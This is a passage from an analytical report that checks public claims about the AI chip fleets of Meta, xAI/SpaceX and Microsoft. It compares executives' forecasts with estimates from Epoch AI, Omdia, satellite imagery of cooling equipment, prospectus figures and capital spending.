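Zuckerberg's wording suggests that the 350,000 figure is Meta's total at the end of 2024 rather than the number it would acquire during the year. On the February call, he said how many H100s Meta would "have" by the end of the year. When Patel brought up the 350,000 GPUs in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April podcast interview, Zuckerberg replied, "That's the whole fleet."

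It is still common to read the 350,000 as the number of H100s Meta would buy in 2024, rather than the total it would own by the end of the year. The Next Platform added the 350,000 to the 150,000 that Omdia had assigned to Meta for 2023 and got a fleet of 500,000. Epoch AI also treats the statement as a purchase plan, for 340,000 Hoppers in 2024. The commenter who suggested the MI300 ratio also asked whether Meta would buy 350,000 chips or accumulate that many, but thought the wording favored accumulation.

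An estimate based on the forecast depends heavily on how many H100s Meta already had. If it had 150,000, it needed only 200,000 more to reach 350,000. The table shows each possible purchase as a share of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates were sold in 2024. The last column instead estimates world sales from Meta's purchases, assuming that Meta bought 11% of the total.

| Basis | Meta's Hopper purchases in 2024 | Share of 2.7 million | World sales if Meta's share was 11% |
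|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast read as purchases | 340,000 | about 12.5% | 3.1 million |
| Forecast read as a year-end fleet | 200,000 | 7.4% | 1.8 million |
| Omdia's estimate | 224,000 | 8.3% | 2.0 million |

Epoch AI took the 11% from analysts' estimates, and 12.5% is close enough to support it. But on the more natural reading of Zuckerberg's words, the forecast implies 7.4%. For the 11% to be right, Meta would have had to buy about 50% more chips than it had planned.

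The 150,000 figure is uncertain too. The Next Platform and The Verge give it as Meta's total for 2023, but PC Gamer reported the same number as Omdia's estimate for a single quarter. If Meta received 150,000 in one quarter, it probably held more than that by the end of 2023 and would have needed fewer than 200,000 more to reach 350,000 in 2024.

### What outside estimates suggest

If the forecast refers to Meta's total fleet, Omdia's figures are close to it. They are 150,000 Hoppers for 2023 and 224,000 for 2024, a total of 374,000, which is 7% more than Zuckerberg forecast. Epoch AI suspects the 2024 figure might cover only part of the year, in which case Meta would have ended the year further above the forecast.

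Estimates based on revenue shares give a larger fleet. Bloomberg's analysts put Meta at 10% of Nvidia's total revenue in August 2024 and at 9.3% in January 2025. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers, so those shares equal 11.4% and 10.6% of data center revenue. Omdia's proportions give about 9.5%.

Applying these shares to 2.7 million Hoppers gives Meta about 260,000 to 310,000 in 2024. Adding 150,000 from the year before brings the total to roughly 410,000 to 460,000. That total would be well above a forecast of a 350,000-chip fleet, but the 2024 purchases would be about 10–25% short of a plan to buy 340,000 in one year. This assumes that Meta's share of Hoppers matched its share of data center revenue.

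Meta's capital spending is another check, and a more informative one than Google's or Amazon's, because Meta relies mostly on Nvidia for AI chips, while Google and Amazon also spend heavily on their own. Epoch AI calculated how much Meta would have paid Nvidia at an 11% share and compared that with its total capital spending. The ratio rose through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, when Meta spent $38–40 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

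The 30% result is plausible, but so are the alternatives. Scaling it in proportion gives about 20% of capital spending for a 7.4% share and 34% for a 12.5% share. Any of these would have left enough money for the buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers Meta also had to pay for. The check can rule out a share of 25%, which would have taken about two-thirds of the budget, but it can't show which of the two readings of the forecast is right.

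Epoch AI used the same comparison to raise Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%. A second method, which estimates how much of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia, gave about 11%. The adjustment is therefore a judgment, and Epoch AI describes the evidence as consistent with the analysts' estimates rather than as a full model.

### The clusters Meta described

The most direct evidence of what Meta built comes from its descriptions of individual clusters. In the March 2024 post, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which it was using for Llama 3, its next language model. The clusters used different network technologies so that Meta could compare them. In a later history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) dated both to late 2023 and said its engineers had sized each one to use all the power in one data center building, typically in the low tens of megawatts.

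Meta emptied five production data centers to build a larger, single cluster of 129,000 H100s, which took a matter of months. The post gives no completion date. Epoch AI dates a cluster of 100,000 H100s to late 2024. This is probably the same cluster, either at an earlier stage or with its size rounded.

If the three clusters are separate, they contain about 178,000 H100s, or about half of the 350,000. Epoch AI notes that Meta may have merged the two older clusters into the large one, which could lower the documented number to 129,000. Meta described these chips as built, so they give a firmer minimum than any forecast. Meta hasn't publicly said where the remaining H100s are, which number at least 170,000.

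Meta probably never meant most of the fleet for training large language models. Zuckerberg told Patel that much of it went toward recommending Reels videos and ranking the Facebook and Instagram feeds, and that Meta also needed an unusually large amount of computing power to serve its users. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 248,000 H100e for frontier AI work at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 124,000 to 480,000. The company's total of 600,000 H100e therefore probably overstates its AI laboratory's resources by a factor of more than two.

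### Epoch AI's later estimates

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of Meta's whole fleet at the end of 2024 and 2025. The figures below are in H100e, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 603,000 (448,000–804,000) | 1.84 million (1.42–2.37 million) |
| AMD chips owned | 220,000 (152,000–320,000) | 458,000 (344,000–614,000) |
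| All chips owned | 829,000 (658,000–1.05 million) | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84 million) |
| Operational | 562,000 (368,000–778,000) | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29 million) |

Epoch AI notes in a footnote that its estimate of 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips equals Meta's forecast for the end of 2024. But Zuckerberg's 600,000 included "other GPUs". If those included AMD's chips, the forecast should be compared with Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's whole fleet. That estimate is 38% above the forecast, and even the bottom of its interval is above 600,000. If Zuckerberg meant working chips, the estimate of 562,000 is 6% below the forecast, well within the margin of error.

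Epoch AI gives Meta's total as "over 700k" in the same footnote, but the model's central estimate is 829,000. Epoch AI also describes the 100,000-H100 cluster as roughly 15% of Meta's computing power, which implies a total of about 670,000. The two lower figures may come from an earlier version of the model. All three are within the interval, but a reader could take noticeably different totals from the same document.

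Epoch AI's Nvidia estimate is also hard to reconcile with a fleet of only 350,000 H100s. Some of the remaining 253,000 H100e would have been early Blackwells. If Meta received 11% of the roughly 300,000 Blackwells that Nvidia sold in the quarter ending January 2025, it would have had about 33,000 of them, or some 80,000 H100e. The other 170,000 H100e would require more than 500,000 A100s, far more than The Next Platform guessed. Either Meta bought more Hoppers than Zuckerberg had forecast, or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

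The agreement at 600,000 is therefore weak evidence that the forecast came true. Epoch AI considered the forecast when it assessed Meta's share of Nvidia's sales, although its model doesn't use the forecast as a direct input. Analysts at Omdia and Bloomberg could also have read the forecast months before they published their own figures. If it influenced them, part of the agreement comes from the forecast itself. The interval is also wide enough that any forecast between about 450,000 and 800,000 would have appeared to match.

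### The forecast of 1.3 million GPUs

Zuckerberg made a new forecast on Facebook on January 24, 2025. He wrote that Meta would bring about one gigawatt of computing capacity online that year and "end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs", as quoted by TipRanks. He also planned $60–65 billion of capital spending.

This time the number, 1.3 million, is clearly a stock, and Data Center Dynamics reported it as a fleet. But the unit had changed from H100-equivalents to GPUs, and the new total could include anything from A100s to Blackwells. It therefore can't be validly compared with the previous year's 350,000 H100s, which would imply almost a fourfold increase, or with the 600,000 H100e, which would imply slightly more than a doubling.

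Epoch AI's figure of 2.31 million H100e for Meta at the end of 2025 is a measure of computing power, not a count of GPUs. It can be roughly converted to a count by assuming that each Blackwell equals 2.5 H100e and that Meta's other chips average about one. If Meta had received 13% of the 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October, it would have had 390,000 Blackwells and about 1.7 million GPUs in all. If later deliveries had brought its Blackwells to 600,000, the same computing power would have required only 1.4 million GPUs.

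Both results are above 1.3 million, so Meta probably met the forecast if it counted all the chips it owned. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of the fleet was operational, which would mean about 1.0 to 1.3 million GPUs were running, possibly too few to meet the forecast. Meta has also deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, which aren't GPUs and which Epoch AI leaves out of its total. If Zuckerberg was using "GPUs" loosely, they could have made up a substantial part of the 1.3 million.

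The gigawatt figure allows a separate check. One gigawatt of IT power is enough for about 480,000 Blackwells, or 1.2 million H100e, but only about 680,000 of the less efficient Hoppers. Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's operational fleet grew by almost 1.2 million H100e during 2025, which fits a gigawatt filled mostly with Blackwells. Epoch AI derived that growth from chip sales and an assumed deployment lag, so this agreement is less circular than the one for 2024. The check still compares an estimate with a plan, because Zuckerberg was describing capacity that Meta had yet to build.

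Spending data also suggest that Meta didn't scale back. Its capital spending for 2025 was $72 billion, according to Fortune (2026), above the range Zuckerberg had given in January. But the money could have gone to buildings for later years, so higher spending doesn't prove that more chips arrived by December.

When Zuckerberg opened Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) in January, he didn't say whether Meta had reached 1.3 million GPUs. Susan Li, the finance chief, said Meta had doubled the number of GPUs it used to train one of its advertising models, but she didn't give either number. Meta had already begun to describe its largest projects by power instead of chips. Its 2025 infrastructure history lists Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster then under construction, and Hyperion, which Meta expects to start operating in 2028 and eventually expand to five gigawatts.

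## xAI's Colossus: claims checked by satellite and a share prospectus

Elon Musk's claims about xAI are much easier to check than Meta's forecasts. xAI's main computers are at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment at both. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Its prospectus for that sale includes chip counts and power figures for both sites.

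### The first 100,000 chips

On September 2, 2024, Musk wrote on X that xAI had brought a "100k H100 training cluster" online in 122 days. He expected it to double to 200,000 chips within a few months, 50,000 of them H200s.

Industry experts doubted that xAI had the electricity or the technical ability to run 100,000 H100s in one cluster. That many chips need well over 100 megawatts, and xAI had to supplement the local grid with natural gas turbines. The network was also a concern, because chips can train one model together only if they exchange data fast enough to work like a single computer. The Information, a technology news site, reported that no other company had connected 100,000 GPUs this way, and suggested that Musk might be overstating how many were operating in one cluster.

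Later that month, Semafor reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI had just brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time. Musk's claim was about three weeks early if that was the first time they all ran together, but it may have been correct when he made it if by "online" he meant only installed and powered.

Later sources don't settle the exact date. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, lists 25,000 H100s on August 11 and the full 100,000 on September 2, the day of Musk's post. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, SpaceX repeated the 100,000 chips and the 122 days and put the cluster's power at about 130 megawatts, but it didn't define "online" either.

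### Growth to 230,000 chips and a temporary fall

Epoch AI's record of Colossus 1 continues as follows:

| Date | Computing power (H100e) | IT power | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | First 100,000 H100s |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | Total of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 30,000 Blackwell GPUs added |
| September 17, 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | Some cooling equipment removed |
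| November 7, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | New electrical substation due to be in use |

The doubling that Musk had promised within "a few months" took about five and a half months. On July 22, 2025, he posted that 230,000 GPUs were operational at Colossus 1, including 30,000 GB200s. These new Blackwell GPUs raised the count by 15% but the computing power by 38%, because each is about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100.

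Epoch AI took this breakdown of chips from Musk. The satellite images, permits and statements from the electricity provider help show whether the site could have powered and cooled that many chips, but nobody outside the company has counted them.

In September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate by 67,000 H100e, or about a quarter, based on satellite images. xAI had removed some of its air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers. A third substation looked complete but didn't appear to be connected to the building. Epoch AI kept the lower estimate in October, when construction was still visible around the towers and the substation.

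It restored the higher figure starting November 7 because the substation was due to begin supplying the building that fall. An image from February 2026 supports this, as the substation looked connected and cooling towers had replaced all the chillers, but the exact date of the recovery is still a guess.

The chips probably stayed in the building, so Musk's 230,000 could have remained correct as a count of installed chips even if xAI switched off about a quarter of the computing power. Alternatively, xAI may have kept everything running, and the estimate was too low for two months. A chip count alone can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't change when a company turns some of its chips off.

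The best later evidence for the total is Anthropic's May 2026 announcement that it was leasing Colossus 1. The announcement described the site as having more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic may have repeated SpaceX's numbers, but it was about to pay to use those chips and had good reason to check that they existed.

### How cooling equipment becomes a chip count

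Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data center can't run more chips than it can cool. Modern AI data centers usually need large cooling units around the building or on its roof. Epoch AI converts pictures of these units into chips in four steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch AI fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
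3. Analysts multiply the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead", because the units also remove heat from lights and power supplies. This gives the IT power.
4. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment.

The last two steps are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

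number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is a server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14.

A September 2025 image of Colossus 2 shows 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI estimated could support 200 megawatts of computing. At about 2,100 watts per Blackwell GPU, that is enough for 95,000 chips. SpaceX later reported that the first group of chips there numbered 110,000, so the estimate is about 14% too low. Some of the difference may come from chillers that xAI added after the image was taken, before it finished installing the chips.

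The type of chip matters more when the estimate is in H100 equivalents (H100e). The same 200 megawatts could run about 95,000 Blackwells, equal to roughly 240,000 H100s, or only about 136,000 Hoppers. Analysts who don't know which chips are inside have to infer the type from what the owner was probably buying about a quarter earlier.

In theory, real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the cooling model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has obtained the true capacity for two sites, and its estimates were almost exactly right for both. One was a Google data center in Omaha, where the model gave 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

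At other sites, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these values, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a correct estimate gives only a site's maximum cooling capacity, and a company may install cooling months before the chips that need it.

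### 550,000 chips and a gigawatt

In the same July 2025 post, Musk wrote that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" would start going online at Colossus 2 in a few weeks. This could mean a first batch of 550,000 chips, or the first part of a planned 550,000. Either way, he forecast when chips would start running, but not when all of them would be running. A chip total for that fall that included 550,000 Blackwells from Colossus 2 would have been far too high.

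Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first chips to October 2025, about three months after the post, and puts their number at 110,000. In early September xAI hadn't finished connecting the gas turbines it had installed across the state border in Mississippi.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world. Epoch AI replied that the site's cooling could support only about 350 megawatts. That estimate could have been off by a factor of 1.4, giving a range of 250 to 490 megawatts. Even with an error of a factor of two, the largest that the cooling specifications suggest, the capacity would have been only 700 megawatts.

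Epoch AI's current record gives an even lower figure for that month:

| Date of image | Chips | Computing power (H100e) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | no change | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s added | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300s added | 1.11 million | 946 MW |

The cooling equipment could support 350 megawatts, while the known chips would use 239 megawatts. This gap is unsurprising because xAI was preparing for its next group of chips. Since October, it had added more chillers and a large array of fans that was almost complete, and two similar arrays were apparently under construction.

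The current figures also rely on information that Epoch AI didn't have in January. SpaceX gave the power of each group of chips in its prospectus, and multiplying those numbers by the IT overhead of 1.14 reproduces Epoch AI's record. The first group's 210 megawatts become 239, the first two groups' combined 430 become 490, and the total of 830 for all three becomes 946. Epoch AI now uses the satellite images mainly to date each stage and to check that the site could support it.

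This check is weakest for June. In the prospectus, SpaceX had only predicted that it would install the last 220,000 chips. Epoch AI concluded that the company had installed them on time because the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power equipment about 900. Both estimates are slightly below the 946 megawatts in the record, though well within the method's margin of error. They show that the site was nearly ready for all the chips, but some may not have been running.

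### What SpaceX told investors

In its prospectus, SpaceX described three stages at Colossus 2:

- a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts, which xAI brought online in 91 days
- a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 megawatts, which took 64 days
- an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts, which SpaceX expected to bring online

SpaceX described the first two as finished and the third as planned. By that account, Colossus 2 had 220,000 chips and 430 megawatts when SpaceX filed its prospectus, months after Musk had called the site a gigawatt cluster.

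The power figures also show that SpaceX's "processors" were single GPUs rather than two-GPU superchips. Dividing 210 megawatts by 110,000 processors gives about 1,900 watts each, close to what one Blackwell GPU needs with its share of the server. A superchip would need about twice as much.

The filing gives the number of days each cluster took but no completion dates, so it is not certain how much power Colossus 2 had in January. If work on the second cluster started as soon as the first was running in mid-October, its 64 days would have ended in late December, and Colossus 2 would have had about 490 megawatts of IT power when Musk made his claim. The images suggest a later date, since the first array of fans was still unfinished in mid-January, but on either timeline the site had less than half a gigawatt.

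SpaceX used the word "gigawatt" less precisely in the filing, describing xAI as the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster and stating that the two Colossus sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". The clusters it listed as finished add up to only 560 megawatts, but that total leaves out more than half of the chips at Colossus 1, because SpaceX listed only the first 100,000 there.

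Epoch AI puts the IT power of all the chips at 340 megawatts at Colossus 1 and 490 at Colossus 2, or 830 megawatts in total. Cooling and other building loads would bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.2 gigawatts. The gigawatt Musk cited in January might therefore have been the facility power of both sites, including the second cluster, although he was describing Colossus 2 alone and SpaceX's phrase "compute power" suggests that its own figure excludes cooling.

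The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* adds up the chips in the filing and gets about 540,000. That total includes 220,000 chips that SpaceX was still planning and omits 130,000 at Colossus 1 that the filing doesn't mention. The installed total was probably about 450,000 when SpaceX filed. By the end of June, it was about 670,000 if the expansion was complete.

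### Which claims were false and which were early

Musk's main claims include forecasts, which can turn out to be early or late, and statements about the present, which are either true or false when he makes them.

| Claim | Date | Kind of statement | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s online | September 2024 | Present | All running together about three weeks later |
| 200,000 chips within a few months | September 2024 | Forecast | Reached by February 2025 |
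| 230,000 GPUs operational | July 2025 | Present | Close to Anthropic's figure of more than 220,000 |
| First of 550,000 Blackwells online within weeks | July 2025 | Forecast | First 110,000 by October 2025, all 550,000 around September 2026 |
| Gigawatt cluster operational | January 2026 | Present | 239 to 490 MW at the time, close to a gigawatt in June |

The date for the full 550,000 is an inference. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the additions would bring the total in operation to nearly 1.44 million, which implies that about 780,000 were already running. Subtracting the 230,000 at Colossus 1 leaves 550,000, the number Musk had posted about 14 months earlier.

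Only the gigawatt claim was clearly false when Musk made it, and it was nearly true within about five months. The chips in these claims all seem to have been real. Analysts will often get a reasonable result if they treat such a claim as a forecast and add several months, but they can be badly wrong if they count the chips from the day of the announcement. A gigawatt of these chips would be about 1.16 million H100e, nearly 900,000 more than Epoch AI recorded for Colossus 2 in January. The error would be only about 4% of the world total, but it would make xAI's computing power look more than 2.5 times as large as it was.

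### Why Epoch AI counts only working chips for xAI

Epoch AI has good reasons to measure xAI by its working data centers instead of its purchases. Until the merger, xAI was private and didn't publish regular accounts, and Nvidia's statements about its sales to large cloud companies don't cover it. Most of xAI's known chips are at two sites that satellites can observe. Orders can also mislead, since Nvidia had originally reserved some of xAI's early chips for Tesla, Musk's car company.

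However, the resulting undercount could be large. Epoch AI's estimate of about 550,000 H100e for the end of 2025 is the sum of 276,000 at Colossus 1 and 278,000 at Colossus 2. xAI brought another 110,000 GB300s online within the next few months. If Nvidia had delivered all of them by December 31, xAI would have owned about 830,000 H100e, 50% more than the estimate.

This gap will probably grow if power remains scarce, because a company can then acquire chips faster than it can turn them on. On SpaceX's October 2026 earnings call, Musk told investors that power, cooling and infrastructure were limiting deployment more than chip supply was, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

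Counting only xAI's working chips doesn't affect the world total, because Epoch AI calculates that from Nvidia's sales. Chips that xAI has received but not started would still be included, among those that Epoch AI can't assign to a particular owner. But it distorts comparisons between companies. At the end of 2025, xAI's working chips had about 11% of the computing power that Google owned, or about 16% of what Google had in operation, which is the fairer comparison.

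### The same chips under three names

Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented out a large part of its computing power. SpaceX reported in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic therefore has all of Colossus 1 and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. A newsletter analysis of the filing, robonomics's *SpaceX*, very roughly estimates the second part at about 95,000 GPUs by assuming an average rent of about $5 per GPU-hour.

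Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, starting in October 2026. Saleem's *SpaceX locks Google into a 920 million per month compute deal* describes the agreement as a way to rent out Colossus 1, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's lease of the whole site. robonomics instead compares the price with rents for the newer chips at Colossus 2. Google's price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice the estimated average Anthropic pays, and this difference also suggests newer chips.

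These leases make it easy to count chips more than once. An analyst who added SpaceX's 780,000 GPUs, Anthropic's 220,000 at Colossus 1 and Google's 110,000 would get 1.11 million. If Google's chips were already part of SpaceX's fleet, only 780,000 exist and that total is 42% too high. Including Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would make the error larger.

A list of owners would avoid this by assigning all 780,000 to SpaceX. A list of users would avoid it by assigning Anthropic and Google their shares and SpaceX the rest. On a list of users, an estimate for Google that starts with the chips it owns would miss the ones it rents.

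A signed lease also does not guarantee delivery. According to capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google's payments depended on SpaceX delivering the 110,000 GPUs by September 30, and before then Google could take fewer or cancel. An analyst who added those chips to Google's total at signing would have counted capacity that Google might never receive.

### Capacity and targets in late 2026

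SpaceX now reports its computing capacity in gigawatts every quarter. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) gave figures for the second quarter, the previous quarter and a year earlier. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives the latest figure. The table compares SpaceX's figures with the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites.

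| End of quarter | SpaceX's "nameplate" capacity | Epoch AI's IT power for both sites |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 GW | 0.28 GW |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW, using the April 6 entry |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.29 GW |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | no new estimate |

"Nameplate" normally means the maximum that equipment can handle. SpaceX's numbers are consistently higher than Epoch AI's, perhaps because they include some cooling or smaller sites, but the gap was only about 9% in June 2026. The increase of 0.4 gigawatts that quarter matches the expansion SpaceX had predicted in its prospectus, which is further evidence that the company completed it roughly on time.

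Revenue is some evidence that the chips work. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the AI division brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, nearly triple the second-quarter figure. Anthropic's full fee would account for $3.75 billion of that. Customers are unlikely to keep paying this much for chips they can't use, especially when they can leave with 90 days' notice.

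In August, SpaceX expected to have more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *Business Insider Reports SpaceX 20% Premium for Data Center Assignments* (2026) reports that the target had risen to 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by October. In 金融界's translation, Musk forecasts about 200,000 additional GB300s in each remaining month of the year.

Three months at that rate would add 600,000 chips. SpaceX's figures imply about 2,000 watts per GB300, so the new chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts, bringing the total to 2.9 gigawatts. Reaching 2.5 gigawatts would take 400,000 chips, so SpaceX could miss Musk's chip forecast by a third and still meet its power target. Adding either number of chips would require much faster growth than in the third quarter, when the company added 0.3 gigawatts, or roughly 150,000 chips.

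The planned spending is large enough to reach the target range. SpaceX expected to invest $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter. If the AI division received the same share as in the second quarter, it would get about $30–34 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a complete data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. The money would pay for 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts of complete data centers, or 1.2 to 1.3 gigawatts of servers and networking if SpaceX had already paid for the buildings and power supply. These amounts roughly match the two ends of the target range.

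The targets for 2027 are far larger. In August, Musk expected SpaceX to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. The Decoder calculated that this could require more than two million of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs. Eleven weeks later, according to 金融界, Musk said he would be surprised if the total was below 13 gigawatts. He also planned to have a single training cluster with 440,000 Vera Rubin units ready by the end of the second quarter.

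Going from 1.7 to 13 gigawatts in 15 months would mean adding more than 2 gigawatts every quarter, about seven times what SpaceX added in the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) consider this possible in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had identified more than 9 gigawatts of potential capacity by early November, including 3.6 gigawatts under construction.

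## Microsoft: chips bought but waiting for power

Microsoft is probably Nvidia's largest customer, but it hasn't published a total for its AI chips. Analysts have to work from a leaked target, broad descriptions of its biggest data centers, and chip counts for a few individual clusters.

| Date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1.8 million GPUs by the end of the year | Leaked internal target |
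| May 2024 | The equivalent of five 14,400-GPU supercomputers built every month | Executive's claim about the past, loosely worded |
| September 2025 | "Hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs at Fairwater in Wisconsin | Plan |
| October 2025 | More than 4,600 GB300 GPUs in one cluster | Report of fact |
| July 2026 | Another gigawatt of capacity added in three months | Report of fact, with no chip count |
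| August 2026 | 300,000 of Microsoft's own Maia chips | Plan reported in the press |

### The leaked target of 1.8 million

The largest number, 1.8 million GPUs by December 2024, comes from an internal document that Business Insider's Ashley Stewart described in April of that year. TipRanks' *Microsoft internally targeting 1.8M GPUs by December, Insider says* reported that Microsoft intended to triple its GPUs in 2024. Moomoo, a brokerage with a news service, gave the same target but called the hardware "artificial intelligence chips", and reported that a Microsoft spokesman had declined to comment. But TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Stockpiling AI Chips to Boost Hardware Capability* (2024) described the plan as a doubling.

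If Microsoft meant to triple its fleet, it started the year with 600,000 GPUs and needed 1.2 million more. If it meant to double it, it started with 900,000 and needed another 900,000. Omdia estimates that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hoppers in 2024, far fewer than it needed in either case. Epoch AI's estimate that Microsoft accounts for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue implies about 600,000, when applied to the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers sold that year and corrected slightly for Microsoft's lower prices.

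Nvidia's statements make it very unlikely that Microsoft bought 1.2 million Hoppers. That would have been 44% of all Hoppers sold in 2024. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle together made up 45–50% of Nvidia's data center revenue that year, so Amazon, Google and Oracle would have bought almost nothing.

One public statement suggests Microsoft was buying faster than Omdia thought. In May 2024, Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, said the company had built the equivalent of five of its November 2023 supercomputers every month since then. Lockwood, in *Microsoft supercomputers*, puts that machine at 14,400 H100s. Five a month would be 72,000 H100s, or about 430,000 in six months, nearly as many as Omdia estimated for the whole year. But Russinovich was comparing sizes, not counting chips, and Lockwood thinks he confused servers with GPUs elsewhere in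 the same talk.

### What could count as a GPU

Microsoft also bought chips other than Hoppers in 2024. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 30% of AMD's MI300X chips and Meta about 50%. Epoch AI considers these shares high, but combined with its estimate of Meta's AMD fleet, they imply that Microsoft bought roughly 100,000 AMD chips. A 21% share of the first Blackwell chips adds about 60,000.

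| Chips Microsoft probably received | Number |
|---|---|
| Hoppers | 485,000 to 600,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 100,000 |
| Blackwells, through January 2025 | 60,000 |
| Total | 645,000 to 760,000 |

The total is still at least 140,000 short of a doubling and 440,000 short of a tripling. Several other definitions of "GPU" could narrow the gap:

- **Older and smaller GPUs.** Microsoft may have counted every GPU in its cloud, including those for graphics and video. This could explain how it already had 600,000 at the start of 2024, but not how it would add 1.2 million, since Epoch AI estimates that 95% of the Nvidia GPUs sold that year were Hoppers.
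- **Orders.** By January 2025 Microsoft had reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. At a little under $50,000 per GPU, that is more than 200,000 GPUs. Counting them as ordered instead of delivered raises the total to as much as 900,000, enough for a doubling.
- **Rented chips.** Even if Microsoft had also counted the GPUs it rented, and had rented all 250,000 that CoreWeave had at the end of 2024, the total would be at most 1.15 million.

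Counting dies wouldn't help, because a Hopper chip has only one. Counting in H100 equivalents (H100e) makes the starting figure harder to explain, because an A100 would count as less than a third of an H100.

A count in A100 equivalents would fit surprisingly well. The investment bank DA Davidson estimated that Microsoft spent $4.5 billion on Nvidia chips in 2023, according to Moomoo, and a Microsoft executive called the figure roughly right. That would buy 130,000 to 170,000 H100s, each worth about 3.2 A100s. If Microsoft also owned a fifth of the A100s sold in 2022, its fleet would have equaled 600,000 to 720,000 A100s, and about 400,000 more H100s could have tripled it. However, none of the press accounts mentions such a unit, and with this many possible definitions, one was likely to fit by chance.

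The 1.8 million figure is therefore a poor basis for a global total, because it was a target, its unit is unknown, and the most obvious reading conflicts with Nvidia's disclosures.

### What the budget allows

Microsoft's capital spending limits how many chips it could have bought. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft Acquired Nearly 500,000 NVIDIA "Hopper" GPUs This Year* (2024) reports Omdia's estimate that Microsoft spent more than $30 billion on servers in 2024. At about $28,000 each, 1.2 million Hoppers would have cost $34 billion, leaving little or nothing for ordinary servers.

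Epoch AI's comparison with Microsoft's total capital spending also supports the lower estimate. Epoch AI found that if Microsoft had accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024, those purchases would have taken about 30% of its capital spending that year. A 44% share would have taken 63%, which is hard to believe for a company that was also paying for land, buildings and power equipment.

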